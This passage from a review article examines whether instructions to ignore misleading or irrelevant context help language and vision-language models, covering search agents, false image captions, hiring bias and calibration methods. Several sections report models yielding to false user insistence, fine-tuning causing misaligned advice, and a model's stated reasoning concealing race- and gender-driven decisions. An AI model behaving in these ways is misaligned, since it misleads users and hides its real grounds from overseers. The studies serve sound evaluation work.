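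Hong and colleagues also tested switching off attention heads linked to distraction. Across four models, this raised average accuracy from 40.8% to 58.8% when the added sentence pointed to a wrong option, but lowered it from 78.5% to 32.9% when the sentence pointed to the correct one. The change made the models avoid whichever option the sentence suggested instead of ignoring the sentence. Blocking attention to the sentence gave about 65% accuracy in both cases, as expected if the models ignored it.

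### Search agents, and a closer comparison with training

None of these experiments both trained a model against distractors and gave the untrained model a well-worded relevance instruction. Research on search agents comes closer because it compares prompting and training on the same task, selecting useful text. A *search agent* is a model that repeatedly writes a query, reads the results and decides whether to search again.

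Xue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Context Interference for Reliable and Efficient Search Agents*, describe an agent that was asked who directed the film *Lost Command*. The search also returned an article about *The Command*, an Iranian film from 2005, and the agent named that film's director. When the researchers cut the results from 1,287 tokens to the 143 relevant ones, the agent answered correctly.

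Across seven sets of questions, an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B got search results containing the right answer 52.6% of the time, but it found and gave that answer for only 24.4% of all questions. Removing documents from earlier searches raised overall accuracy only from 27.5% to 29.6%, so the researchers concluded that the latest results cause most of the interference. They then had a model extract the relevant information from each new set of results before the agent read it.

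| Extraction method | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B agent | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-3B agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| The agent's own model, with a prompt | 29.2% | 24.5% |
| The same model, after fine-tuning | 32.2% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4, with a prompt | 33.2% | 28.7% |

A prompt alone raised the 7B agent's score by 1.7 points, and fine-tuning raised it by 4.7. The prompt barely helped the 3B agent. The comparison is somewhat biased towards training, because the fine-tuned models learned from GPT-4's extractions while the untrained ones had only the prompt. The prompt also asked for useful text to be extracted, which is more demanding than telling the agent to ignore the rest, and the agent's own prompt contained no instruction to ignore anything.

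*Escaping the Context Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar pattern on another search benchmark. An agent succeeded on 32.7% of tasks with its full context. Success fell to 30.4% when an untrained 7B model followed generic instructions to select what the agent should keep. After the 7B model was trained with reinforcement learning, success rose to 34.9%.

These results suggest that prompting is often too weak for small models, which struggle to pick out the useful text even when told to. They don't support the same conclusion for stronger models, because GPT-4 was only prompted and its extractions helped both agents more than those of the fine-tuned small models.

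## Answering from an image when the accompanying text is wrong

A vision-language model can check doubtful text against the picture, and an instruction can tell it which of the two to trust. Unlike with retrieved documents, the model then doesn't have to work out which sentences to ignore. In tests with false descriptions and misleading messages, such instructions usually raised accuracy, but they recovered less than a third of the loss the text had caused.

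### Models that follow a false description

Deng and colleagues used 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and web pages. They paired each question with three kinds of text: accurate text that gives away the answer, false text that leads to a different answer, and an unrelated Wikipedia passage. One photograph shows a pizza topped with green pepper, and the question is which green vegetable is on the pizza. In the false text, the vegetable is broccoli.

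The table shows the results in per cent on the photographs for seven of the ten models, all of them from 2024.

| Model | Image only | With accurate text | With false text | Text preference ratio, false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 77.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 89.3 | 70.8 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 | 87.5 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 92.8 | 50.8 | 29.2 |
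| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3 | 88.6 | 49.3 | 59.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 | 93.1 | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 92.3 | 28.7 | 85.5 |

The *text preference ratio* covers only questions for which the model gives one answer from the image alone and another from the text alone:

text preference ratio = text answers / (text answers + image answers)

The ratio excludes answers that match neither source, so it can be misleading. Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio of only 29% but lost 35 points of accuracy. Since the researchers compared answers by exact match, a small difference in wording may be enough to exclude an answer.

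These losses occurred even though every prompt warned the model that the text might contain errors. The web-page prompt, which asked the model to identify the brand behind a page, also called the screenshot "the primary information" and warned that the text might contain adversarial attacks. When Deng and colleagues inserted an invented brand name, MobrisPremier, into the page's text, Molmo-7B-D's accuracy still fell from 87% to 41%, while Claude Sonnet's stayed at 90%. The study did not test prompts without the warnings, so the warnings may account for part of some models' robustness.

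Deng and colleagues suggest that models favour text because they learn from far more text than images. They show mathematically that such an imbalance raises an upper limit on the model's expected error on image tasks. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because a higher limit doesn't mean that the actual error is higher, or that the model will follow the text when it contradicts the image.

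### Telling the model to focus on the image

Deng and colleagues then tested a more direct instruction on two models: "Please focus on the image to answer the question." They compared it with fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, which covered five types in equal numbers: text only, ordinary questions about images, and questions about images with accurate, false or irrelevant text added.

Each cell shows three accuracies in per cent: the original model, the same model with the instruction, and the fine-tuned model.

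| Model and task | With false text | With accurate text | With irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, photographs | 28.7 → 34.3 → 71.3 | 92.3 → 92.3 → 87.6 | 79.4 → 78.2 → 77.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, documents | 10.0 → 9.8 → 42.8 | 90.8 → 88.6 → 75.5 | 52.4 → 49.4 → 50.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, mathematics | 19.7 → 21.8 → 23.5 | 74.8 → 70.6 → 68.7 | 28.4 → 31.2 → 32.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, photographs | 50.8 → 54.8 → 82.7 | 92.8 → 92.6 → 87.0 | 83.7 → 82.8 → 84.0 |
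| Qwen2-VL-7B, documents | 57.5 → 57.8 → 84.3 | 95.1 → 94.7 → 93.1 | 89.9 → 89.8 → 89.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, mathematics | 28.9 → 29.3 → 40.3 | 77.8 → 78.1 → 74.0 | 54.9 → 54.9 → 57.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, web pages | 86.5 → 87.1 → 88.8 | 88.9 → 88.5 → 90.1 | 70.2 → 77.8 → 87.4 |

When false text accompanied photographs, the instruction raised accuracy by 5.6 points for LLaVA and 4.0 for Qwen, recovering about a ninth of the lost accuracy in each case. It had almost no effect on documents. The largest gain, 7.6 points, was on web pages with irrelevant text, which offered no competing answer.

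Qwen seems to have barely responded to the instruction. Its average text preference ratio was 16.8% when it was instructed to focus on the text and 14.2% when it was instructed to focus on the image.

Fine-tuning did far better with false text, recovering more than four-fifths of the loss on photographs. The training questions and the test's photograph questions came from the same collection but didn't overlap. The improvement carried over well to documents but much less to mathematics, where LLaVA gained only 3.8 points.

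Fine-tuning also lowered LLaVA's accuracy on documents with accurate text by 15 points, compared with 2 points for the instruction. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to rely less on text in general, as well as to recognise false text. Deng and colleagues found that the text-only examples helped to limit this, because models trained without them tended to reject text indiscriminately.

### Persuasive messages from the user

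Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, tested models with false claims from the user. To build their benchmark, ConText-VQA, they started with 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and kept the 920 that all eleven of their models answered correctly. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four messages arguing for a tempting wrong option.

In one photograph, the highest bird is flying, but the messages contain the false claim that it is sitting. The first is plain insistence. Each of the others adds a false argument about the bird's posture, a claim to expertise in image processing, or a description of how calm the scene feels.

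After one message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.8%. The researchers also gave two of the models neutral messages of the same length, and accuracy stayed close to 100%. The drop therefore came mainly from what the messages claimed, rather than from their length or from lucky answers in the first round.

Zhang and colleagues then added a system prompt reminder for the four proprietary models to examine the image carefully and "ensure your answer is consistent with what you actually see".

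| Model | Accuracy after one message | With the reminder | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.6% | 89.0% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 74.6% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.4% | 36.0% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.3% | 22.9% | 8% |

The reminder reduced errors by the largest proportion in the strongest model. The researchers note that the weaker models tended to gain more, which is true in percentage points, but these models also had many more errors to correct.

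The reminder helped most when the user simply insisted, raising GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 17% to 33%. When the message contained an argument, a claim to expertise or an emotional appeal, that model gained only about 4 points. GPT-4o was right at least 80% of the time (rounded) with those three kinds of message, but only 26% of the time when the user simply insisted, and the reminder raised that to just 32%. Perhaps GPT-4o treated the insistence as an order to give a certain answer, in which case it could have seen the bird correctly and still answered "sitting".

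Without the reminder, the messages misled the models on 48% of questions about recognising objects and 78% of those requiring reasoning or outside knowledge. An instruction to check the image helps less with the second kind, because the image doesn't contain everything the model needs.

Every message in ConText-VQA is wrong, and the models had already answered every question correctly. The experiment therefore can't show whether the reminder would make a model reject a user's valid correction.

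### False text that supports one of the options

Some false texts do almost no harm. *When Helpful Text Hurts* (Le, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on four sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, changing only the text added to the image, question and options.

One photograph shows boys building sandcastles, and the other answer options are tunnelling, fighting and eating. A text about the boys flying a kite is false but doesn't favour any of the options. A text about them wrestling and shoving suggests "fighting" without using the word. The table averages the published accuracies over all models and question sets.

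| Added text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.1% |
| Accurate and relevant to the question | 87.3% |
| Accurate but irrelevant to the question | 77.0% |
| Unrelated passage | 77.0% |
| False, supports no option | 76.9% |
| False, supports a wrong option | 54.6% |

Only the false text that supported a wrong option noticeably lowered accuracy. Length is unlikely to explain this result. The other false texts were shorter, but the unrelated passages did no harm even though they were longer than both kinds of false text on three of the four question sets. The result also fits the large losses in the experiments by Deng and colleagues, whose false descriptions always pointed to a particular wrong answer.

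Le and colleagues did not compare their method with an instruction to trust the image. Accuracy fell to 54.6% even though every prompt warned that the added text might be irrelevant or inaccurate. They left out further prompts partly because Deng and colleagues had already found that prompting gave no consistent solution. But a warning to be careful is weaker than an order to put the image first, and Le and colleagues tested newer models.

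Their method changes the model's hidden states instead. The main stage finds the image tokens most similar to the question, then shifts the text tokens towards them:

new state = old state + β · (average of the selected image tokens − last token of the added text)

The strength β was between 0.2 and 0.6. Together with a fixed correction that contributed little, this raised average accuracy by 7.0 points when the text supported a wrong option, recovering about a third of the loss. The researchers searched for the best-performing settings for each model and question set separately, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

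Average accuracy with accurate text fell by 1.3 points, and one model lost 3.5 points on one set of questions, even though the shift should in theory almost vanish when the text agrees with the image. The method avoids only some of the over-correction that a general distrust of text would cause.

### When the model misreads the image

Telling a model to trust the image can help only if the model has interpreted the image correctly. In many vision-language models, an encoder processes the image before it is combined with the prompt, so an instruction can't restore details that the encoder has lost. The model may also have the details but connect them wrongly, such as by attributing an action to the wrong person.

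Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, tried to separate errors in perception from errors in the final decision. The models they tested had to fill a gap in a caption, such as the sport in a sentence about women playing on a beach. In the photograph, the women are playing soccer while some men play volleyball. The caption contains nothing false, but its wording makes "volleyball" the likely word for a language model, which may choose it despite the picture.

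To find out what the models had perceived, the researchers asked them yes-or-no questions in three stages:

1. Is anyone playing soccer?
2. Are the women playing soccer, and are the men playing volleyball?
3. Are the women playing volleyball, and are the men playing soccer?

When they kept the wrong word that the caption suggested, four models passed the first stage 64% to 93% of the time and the second 74% to 89%. They passed the third only 16% to 30% of the time, compared with 53% to 61% when the image had corrected the wrong word.

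Fang and colleagues conclude that rejecting a misleading visual cue is a critical step. However, the right answer is always "yes" in the first two stages and always "no" in the third. A model that tends to answer "yes" would produce much the same pattern, so the low scores in the third stage may not reflect perception alone.

When a model passed all three stages, it filled the gap correctly 90% to 98% of the time. The researchers also measured how strongly the caption alone favoured the word that the model would guess without the image:

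strength = P(guessed word) / (P(guessed word) + P(correct word))

A strength of 0.99 corresponds to a decision margin of about 4.6 in favour of the guess. Accuracy was 2 to 8 points lower above that level than below it, even though the model had answered all the questions about the picture correctly.

Telling the model to trust the image is most likely to fix these remaining errors, because the model apparently has the right information. If it misperceives the women as playing volleyball, the same instruction would only reinforce the mistake. But the instruction can fail even when the model perceives the image correctly. In ConText-VQA, the models had answered every question correctly before receiving the message, and the reminder still removed at most 29% of the errors.

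Fang and colleagues discuss possible remedies but did not test an instruction. The closest they came was rewording captions without changing the meaning. In one caption, a woman holds a mushroom "up to" a girl's face, and the model filled the gap with "nose". Changing "up to" to "in front of" cut the strength of its guess of "nose" from 0.998 to 0.148, and the model answered "face". The researchers selected such pairs of captions to show that the effect can occur, so these examples don't show how often rewording would work.

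### What it costs to ignore accurate text

Suppose that an instruction worked perfectly and the model relied on the image alone. Its accuracy would then equal its image-only accuracy, whatever the text contained. It would gain *g* points on questions with false text but lose *c* points on those with accurate text. If a share *q* of the texts is false and the rest are accurate, the instruction pays off when

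q · g > (1 − q) · c, or q > c / (g + c)

The table applies this to the accuracies that Deng and colleagues measured.

| Model and task | Image-only accuracy | Gain with false text (g) | Loss with accurate text (c) | Share of false texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, photographs | 79.5% | 50.8 | 12.9 | 20% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, documents | 53.6% | 43.6 | 37.2 | 46% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, mathematics | 35.8% | 16.1 | 39.0 | 71% |
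| Qwen2-VL-7B, photographs | 85.5% | 34.7 | 7.3 | 17% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, documents | 90.5% | 33.0 | 4.6 | 12% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, mathematics | 55.4% | 26.5 | 22.4 | 46% |

The worse a model is at reading the image, the more it depends on accurate text. LLaVA answers only about half of the document questions correctly from the image alone, but 91% with an accurate description. Relying on the image would improve its accuracy only if almost half of the descriptions were false. Qwen reads the documents well without a description, so relying on the image would help it if only one description in eight were false. If one text in ten were false, both models would be less accurate on all three tasks if they always followed the instruction to rely on the image.

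## Why the same instruction helps some items and models and harms others

Irrelevant context affects items differently. It may make one answer wrong, correct another, and leave most unchanged. The same instruction to ignore it can therefore fix some answers and break others, and the balance may differ between models.

### Small averages, large changes

The experiments in which Zhang and colleagues put made-up words in front of exam questions give a good picture of what an instruction would have to correct. They asked each question 20 times without the made-up words and 20 times with them. For question *i*, the change in accuracy is

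Δ_i = share correct with the added text − share correct without it

*Instability* is the average size of this change over all N questions, ignoring its sign:

instability = (1/N) · Σ |Δ_i|

*Worst-tail degradation* is the average drop in accuracy on the 10% of questions where accuracy fell the most. Suppose a test has ten questions. Accuracy rises by 50 points on one question and 10 on another, falls by 60 on a third question, and stays the same on the other seven. Average accuracy hasn't changed, but instability is 12 points and worst-tail degradation is 60.

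Both measures include ordinary variation between runs, so the researchers estimated this variation from the answers without added text and subtracted it. For GPT-5.4 on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, the worst tenth of the questions lost 36.8 points, 10.6 of them due to chance.

The table shows the corrected results on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points except for the first column of figures.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
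|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, but its accuracy on its worst tenth of questions fell by 4 to 12 points. The largest effects were on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Mistral Large 3 lost 53.2 points on its worst tenth there. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an instability of 13.6 on GPQA, and its average accuracy rose by 8.5 points with the meaningless text.

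The errors often had no visible connection to the added text. Without that text, GPT-5.4 first chose 19 for 22 / 2 + 9, then worked out that the answer was 20 and corrected itself. With the made-up words in front, it chose 19 and explained that 11 + 9 = 19. On a question about which vowel lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, it wrongly chose Z without the added text and correctly chose E with it. Among the MMLU-Pro questions that became much harder for GPT-5.4, about 62% of the new errors were calculation mistakes. A relevance instruction tells the model what to ignore, but in these cases the model wasn't using the made-up words in any obvious way, so it is unclear what the instruction would change.

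### Which questions change

The questions that changed were different for each model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Random variation in the scores is unlikely to be the only reason for this, because each model's own changes were fairly consistent. When Zhang and colleagues split a model's answers into two halves, the changes in one half correlated with those in the other at 0.60 to 0.87.

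The added text tended to change answers more on questions the model answered inconsistently without it, which is expected if answers flip mainly near the decision boundary. The relationship was modest (rank correlation 0.21), and inconsistency barely predicted whether accuracy would rise or fall.

Which questions were affected also depended on the length of the text. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens of made-up words correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000 tokens.

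Letting GPT-5.4 reason briefly before answering sharply reduced both instability and the worst-tail loss, but raising reasoning effort from medium to high did not reduce the worst-tail loss further. At high effort, calculation errors had mostly disappeared, but the model still sometimes applied the wrong rule or answered a different question than the one asked. For GPT-4.1, asking for step-by-step thinking instead of a brief explanation cut the worst-tail loss on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. It helped less on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where the loss fell from 11.8 to 7.6 points.

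Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made two open models less stable. The worst-tail loss rose from 13.7 to 21.3 points in Qwen3.5-9B and from 24.5 to 40.7 in Gemma 4 12B. Gemma's average loss shrank from 0.5 to 0.1 points even as its worst-tail loss grew, so these results need not contradict Liu and Chu's finding that instruction tuning made Llama-3.1-8B lose much less accuracy to an irrelevant fact. The base and post-trained versions of Gemma were also affected on different questions, with a correlation of 0.01.

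Zhang and colleagues did not test a relevance instruction, since their prompts asked only for an answer with a brief explanation or step-by-step reasoning. Their results still suggest a limit on what such an instruction can do. A fixed sentence does not identify which questions the added text is hurting, and those questions would be hard to list because they differ between models, between versions of a model, and between short and long texts. Unless the model can detect the harm itself, the instruction will also affect questions where the text was harmless or had helped.

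### Repairs, breaks and initial accuracy

The effect of any such change on accuracy depends on how many answers it repairs and how many it breaks. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not a Policy*, write the net effect as

change in accuracy = b · r − (1 − b) · h

where b is the share of answers that were wrong before the change, r is the share of those wrong answers that it corrects, and h is the share of right answers that it spoils.

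Suppose an instruction corrects 10% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. A model that was right half the time gains 2.5 percentage points, but one that was right 80% of the time loses 2 points because it has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil. At 80% accuracy, the instruction breaks even only if it corrects wrong answers at four times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

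The two rates can also differ greatly between models. Hu and colleagues asked models questions about company financial reports and increased the retrieved text from 3,000 to 12,000 characters.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 11.1% → 9.9% | 3.2% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 26.2% → 20.4% | 5.8% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 60.7% → 62.5% | 12.6% | 5.2% |

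The 27B model started with more correct answers than the other two models but lost few of them. It also belongs to a newer generation, so its size may not be the only reason. Adding retrieved text differs from adding an instruction, and some of the text was useful, but the same formula applies to both. An average gain on one model is weak evidence of the gain on another unless both rates are similar.

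### An instruction to distinguish contexts

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction that helped on one task and sometimes did harm on others. They fine-tuned four small open models on advice that was appropriate in its original setting, then asked the models about settings where similar advice would be wrong. They call the resulting errors *context confusion*.

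In the privacy task, the training examples recommended keeping data when there was a good reason to, such as keeping the full recordings from a wildlife survey. The test included questions such as whether a smart-home service needs consent before it keeps background sounds. A model used as a judge rated 0.2% to 2.4% of the models' answers on this task as misaligned before training, and 11.9% to 31.2% afterwards.

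The researchers then added an instruction telling the model that appropriate behaviour depends on the context and that it should distinguish carefully between situations, even when they are described in similar language. This reduced misaligned answers on the privacy task by up to 6 percentage points. On the other two tasks, which concerned gender equality and physical safety, the instruction sometimes increased misaligned answers, particularly in the Llama models.

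Examples of good answers from the test domain worked much better, almost eliminating the problem except for Llama-3-8B on gender equality. An example shows the model what a good answer looks like in that domain, whereas the instruction leaves it to work out which differences matter. That may be hard for these models because their hidden states for the training questions and the privacy questions were very similar.

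These errors come from fine-tuning, and the prompt contains no distractor, so they are not context-induced. The experiment is still relevant because the instruction requires much the same skill as a relevance instruction. The model has to recognise which of the things it has learned apply to the case.

### Added text can flip answers by itself

An instruction is also extra text, and extra text can change answers regardless of its meaning. Wang and colleagues saw this when they inserted their "possibly related" introduction with no caption after it. Yu, Heyman and colleagues (2026), in *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods*, studied the effect more systematically with five kinds of text that other researchers have used to improve answers: blank spaces, a copy of a sentence from the question, a paraphrase of that sentence, an explanation by the model itself, and an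 explanation by GPT-5.4 mini. They inserted each one after every sentence of the question's background text, one position at a time.

The table gives results on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Each pair of figures shows the percentage of insertions that corrected a wrong answer and the percentage that made a right answer wrong.

| Model | Original accuracy | Blank spaces, corrected / spoiled | GPT-5.4 mini's explanation, corrected / spoiled |
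|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 21.2% | 18.8 / 15.3 | 24.1 / 20.0 |
| Gemma 4B | 45.7% | 2.1 / 1.1 | 14.1 / 4.7 |
| OLMo 7B | 40.6% | 3.2 / 3.0 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
| Llama 8B | 53.6% | 5.2 / 12.5 | 10.7 / 12.1 |
| Gemma 27B | 67.0% | 1.3 / 0.7 | 9.7 / 2.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 73.4% | 1.4 / 1.4 | 6.3 / 2.9 |

Blank spaces lowered Llama 8B's accuracy by more than 7 points but did not change Qwen 72B's average. Even the explanations, which contain useful information, made every model get some questions wrong that it otherwise answered correctly.

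A random disturbance can also raise accuracy. If a model has 30 wrong answers and 10 right ones close to the decision boundary, a disturbance that flips half of each group corrects 15 answers and spoils 5. Accuracy rises by a net 10 answers, although nothing in the disturbance favours correct ones. If the model's output is deterministic, running the test again gives the same gain, so repetition can't reveal that the effect was random.

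Yu and colleagues therefore devised a *sign-randomisation test*. For each question, they measured the margin between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one, and how much the inserted text changed that margin. They then kept the size of each change but randomised its direction, repeating this 1,000 times to see how many answers would flip by chance. A method passes if it corrects more wrong answers than the random changes typically do, without turning more correct answers wrong.

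GPT-5.4 mini's explanations passed in 8 of 21 combinations of model and question set, the models' own explanations in 6, and blank spaces in 4. The explanations for Gemma 4B on MedQA raised accuracy by 9.3 points but failed because they also turned more right answers into wrong ones than expected. The gain on those questions is real, but it is less certain to carry over to others.

The positions where an insertion flipped the answer were also hard to predict. A text that flipped the answer at one position did so at about half of the positions in that question on average. None of ten features of the preceding sentence, such as its length or its overlap with the question, predicted these positions much better than chance. Yu and colleagues did not test instructions, but an instruction could similarly flip answers in no particular direction, in addition to any effect of its meaning.

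### Telling a model to disregard an applicant's name

In hiring, an applicant's name is usually a distractor, so an instruction to disregard race and gender is a kind of relevance instruction. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions on more than 100 real résumés. They varied the name and pronouns on each résumé to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant, and asked the model whether to offer an interview.

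With a simple prompt, the interview rates for Black and White applicants were nearly equal. The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows how many percentage points higher the interview rate was for Black applicants than for White applicants. The first column of figures averages the four instructions, and the others show each instruction's results with details about Meta.

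| Model | Simple prompt | Legal reminder | Warning against bias in either direction | Request to check assumptions | Long statement on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.2 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

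No wording was best for every model. The legal reminder left the smallest gap in GPT-4o and the largest in Claude. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each figure is based on only a few hundred decisions. The instructions also ask for different things. The one about assumptions warns against requirements that might exclude protected groups, which could encourage a model to favour those groups.

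The simple prompt may have hidden an existing preference. Mistral recommended 87% of applicants for interview with the simple prompt but only 40% with the realistic one. If a model recommends nearly everyone, a slight preference changes few decisions. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o recommended only about three quarters of applicants with the simple prompt and still showed almost no gap.

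The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender on 63 résumés, but it never mentioned either in its reasoning. Given the same résumé, it recommended interviewing Tamika Williams but rejected Todd Baker, citing much the same strengths both times. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to check whether an instruction worked.

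Karvonen and Marks got better results in four open models by editing their hidden states. At every layer, they moved the components linked to race and gender to the midpoint between the averages for the two groups. This kept the average gap below 2.5 points in every setting they tested, but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

Every prompt in their experiment included an anti-bias instruction, so the results show that a gap remained but not how large it would have been without the instruction. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with and without such an instruction in Japanese. Five models scored 60 résumés from 1 to 10, with each résumé shown under 12 male and 12 female names. Without the instruction, the same résumé scored 0.16 points higher on average under a female name.

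The instruction told the model to disregard the applicant's name and gender, and that only the work history was relevant. It reduced the gap by 0.02 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 0.07-point reduction to a 0.02-point increase. The estimated bias fell slightly in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 but rose in Llama 3.3 70B, though differences this small could be due to chance. Replacing the name with a placeholder removed almost the whole gap, as expected, because the name was the only difference between the prompts. But GPT-4o refused to score 42% of the résumés with the placeholder.

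Instructing a model to counteract a known bias would also be risky, because the direction of the bias varies. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and found that the direction had reversed between model generations, though one model still favoured White-sounding names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) cites similarly mixed results for fairness instructions, which reduced disability bias in one study but only hid bias at the surface in another.

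### How to test an instruction

A fair test runs every item in at least four versions, with and without the distractor and, in each case, with and without the instruction. Two more versions, with an unrelated sentence of similar length in place of the instruction, would show how much of the instruction's effect comes from its meaning. If the context is sometimes useful in practice, the test should also include items that depend on it, to check whether the instruction makes the model ignore context it needs.

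The next step is to count repairs and breaks separately. If the instruction repairs R answers and breaks B, a simple measure of the evidence for a net effect is

z = (R − B) / √(R + B)

This is the basis of McNemar's test, which Karvonen and Marks used for their paired decisions. A z of about 2 or more, in either direction, is unlikely to arise by chance. With 60 repairs and 40 breaks, z is 2.0. With 30 repairs and 10 breaks, the net gain is still 20 answers, but z is 3.2, because the instruction changed fewer answers and a larger share of the changes were improvements. Small effects take more items to detect. If an instruction repairs 3% of all items and breaks 2%, the test needs about 2,000 items to reach a z of 2.

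The formula assumes that the items are independent, but the 40 or so variants of each GSM-IC problem are related, so treating them as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Hu and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole financial reports, each with all its questions, to calculate their confidence intervals.

Researchers should choose item subsets before they see the results. When models rate words beside pictures, abstract and concrete words are a sensible choice, since photographs worsened Qwen2.5-VL's concreteness ratings of abstract words and improved those of concrete ones. Selecting the items that the distractor harmed most, then comparing the instructed answers with the same answers used for selection, would overstate the instruction's benefit. Some of the apparent harm is due to chance and would disappear on a second run even without an instruction.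 When Zhang and colleagues used half of GPT-5.4's answers to select the worst tenth of the MMLU-Pro questions and the other half to measure the loss, the loss was 29.0 points instead of 36.8. A test that includes only items the model got wrong also cannot show whether the instruction turns correct answers into wrong ones.

Finally, the test should cover several wordings and several models, in prompts like those people will use. In the hiring experiment with Meta's details, someone who tested only GPT-4o would have chosen the legal reminder, which was the worst of the four for Claude. The wording that scores best probably does so partly by luck, so it needs retesting on new items, and again when the model is updated.

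## Calibration and contrastive methods

An instruction to ignore irrelevant context relies on the model to estimate how much the context has affected its answer and to correct for it. Calibration and contrastive methods make the correction externally. They estimate how much the context changed the answer probabilities, usually by running the model on a second input, and then reverse some or all of that change.

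For a question with two possible answers, each method amounts to adding a number to the decision margin. The methods differ in how they estimate that number and whether it varies between questions.

### Subtracting what the prompt favours by itself

*Contextual calibration*, the method in *Calibrate Before Use*, divides each answer's probability on the real question by its probability when the empty input "N/A" takes the question's place. Dividing probabilities subtracts their logarithms, so with two answers the choice depends on the sign of

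corrected margin = m − m_N/A

Suppose a prompt for classifying film reviews gives "Positive" a probability of 0.7 and "Negative" 0.3 when the review is "N/A". The margin m_N/A is 0.85. If a real review has a margin of 0.5 in favour of "Positive", its corrected margin is 0.5 − 0.85 = −0.35, so the answer becomes "Negative".

On a news classification task, the method raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 43.9% to 73.9% when the prompt had no solved examples, and from 79.1% to 84.3% when it had eight. Sadrieh (2026) explains in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* that the method corrects biases towards common words, the most frequent answer among the examples, and the answer in the last example. These biases are not distractors, but the same subtraction could also remove a bias that a distractor creates towards one answer.

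Wang and colleagues tried this with LLaVA-1.5-7B on the POPE questions about objects in photographs, adding a random sentence after each question. They removed part of the real input, measured the margin that the sentence produced, and subtracted it. The result depended heavily on which part they removed.

| Input used to estimate the sentence's effect | Accuracy | Answers flipped | "Yes" answers |
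|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.2% | 16.5% | 30% |
| Sentence and original image, no question | 84.8% | 6.4% | 42% |
| Sentence and blank image, no question | 83.3% | 8.2% | 39% |
| Sentence, question and blank image | 75.5% | 24.3% | 70% |

Without the added sentence, accuracy was 86.4%. The first two corrections recovered most of the loss, but the last made the model less accurate than it was with no correction. When the question asks whether the picture contains a dog, the correct answer for a blank image is "No", so the image is not neutral. The model presumably leans towards "No" for that reason, and subtracting this lean pushes every answer towards "Yes".

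*Batch Calibration* avoids artificial inputs, having found that both "N/A" and strings of random words could bias the estimate. It averages the model's probabilities over a batch of real questions, without needing their correct answers, and uses that average as the estimate of the prompt's bias:

corrected score of an answer = its probability on this question / its average probability over the batch

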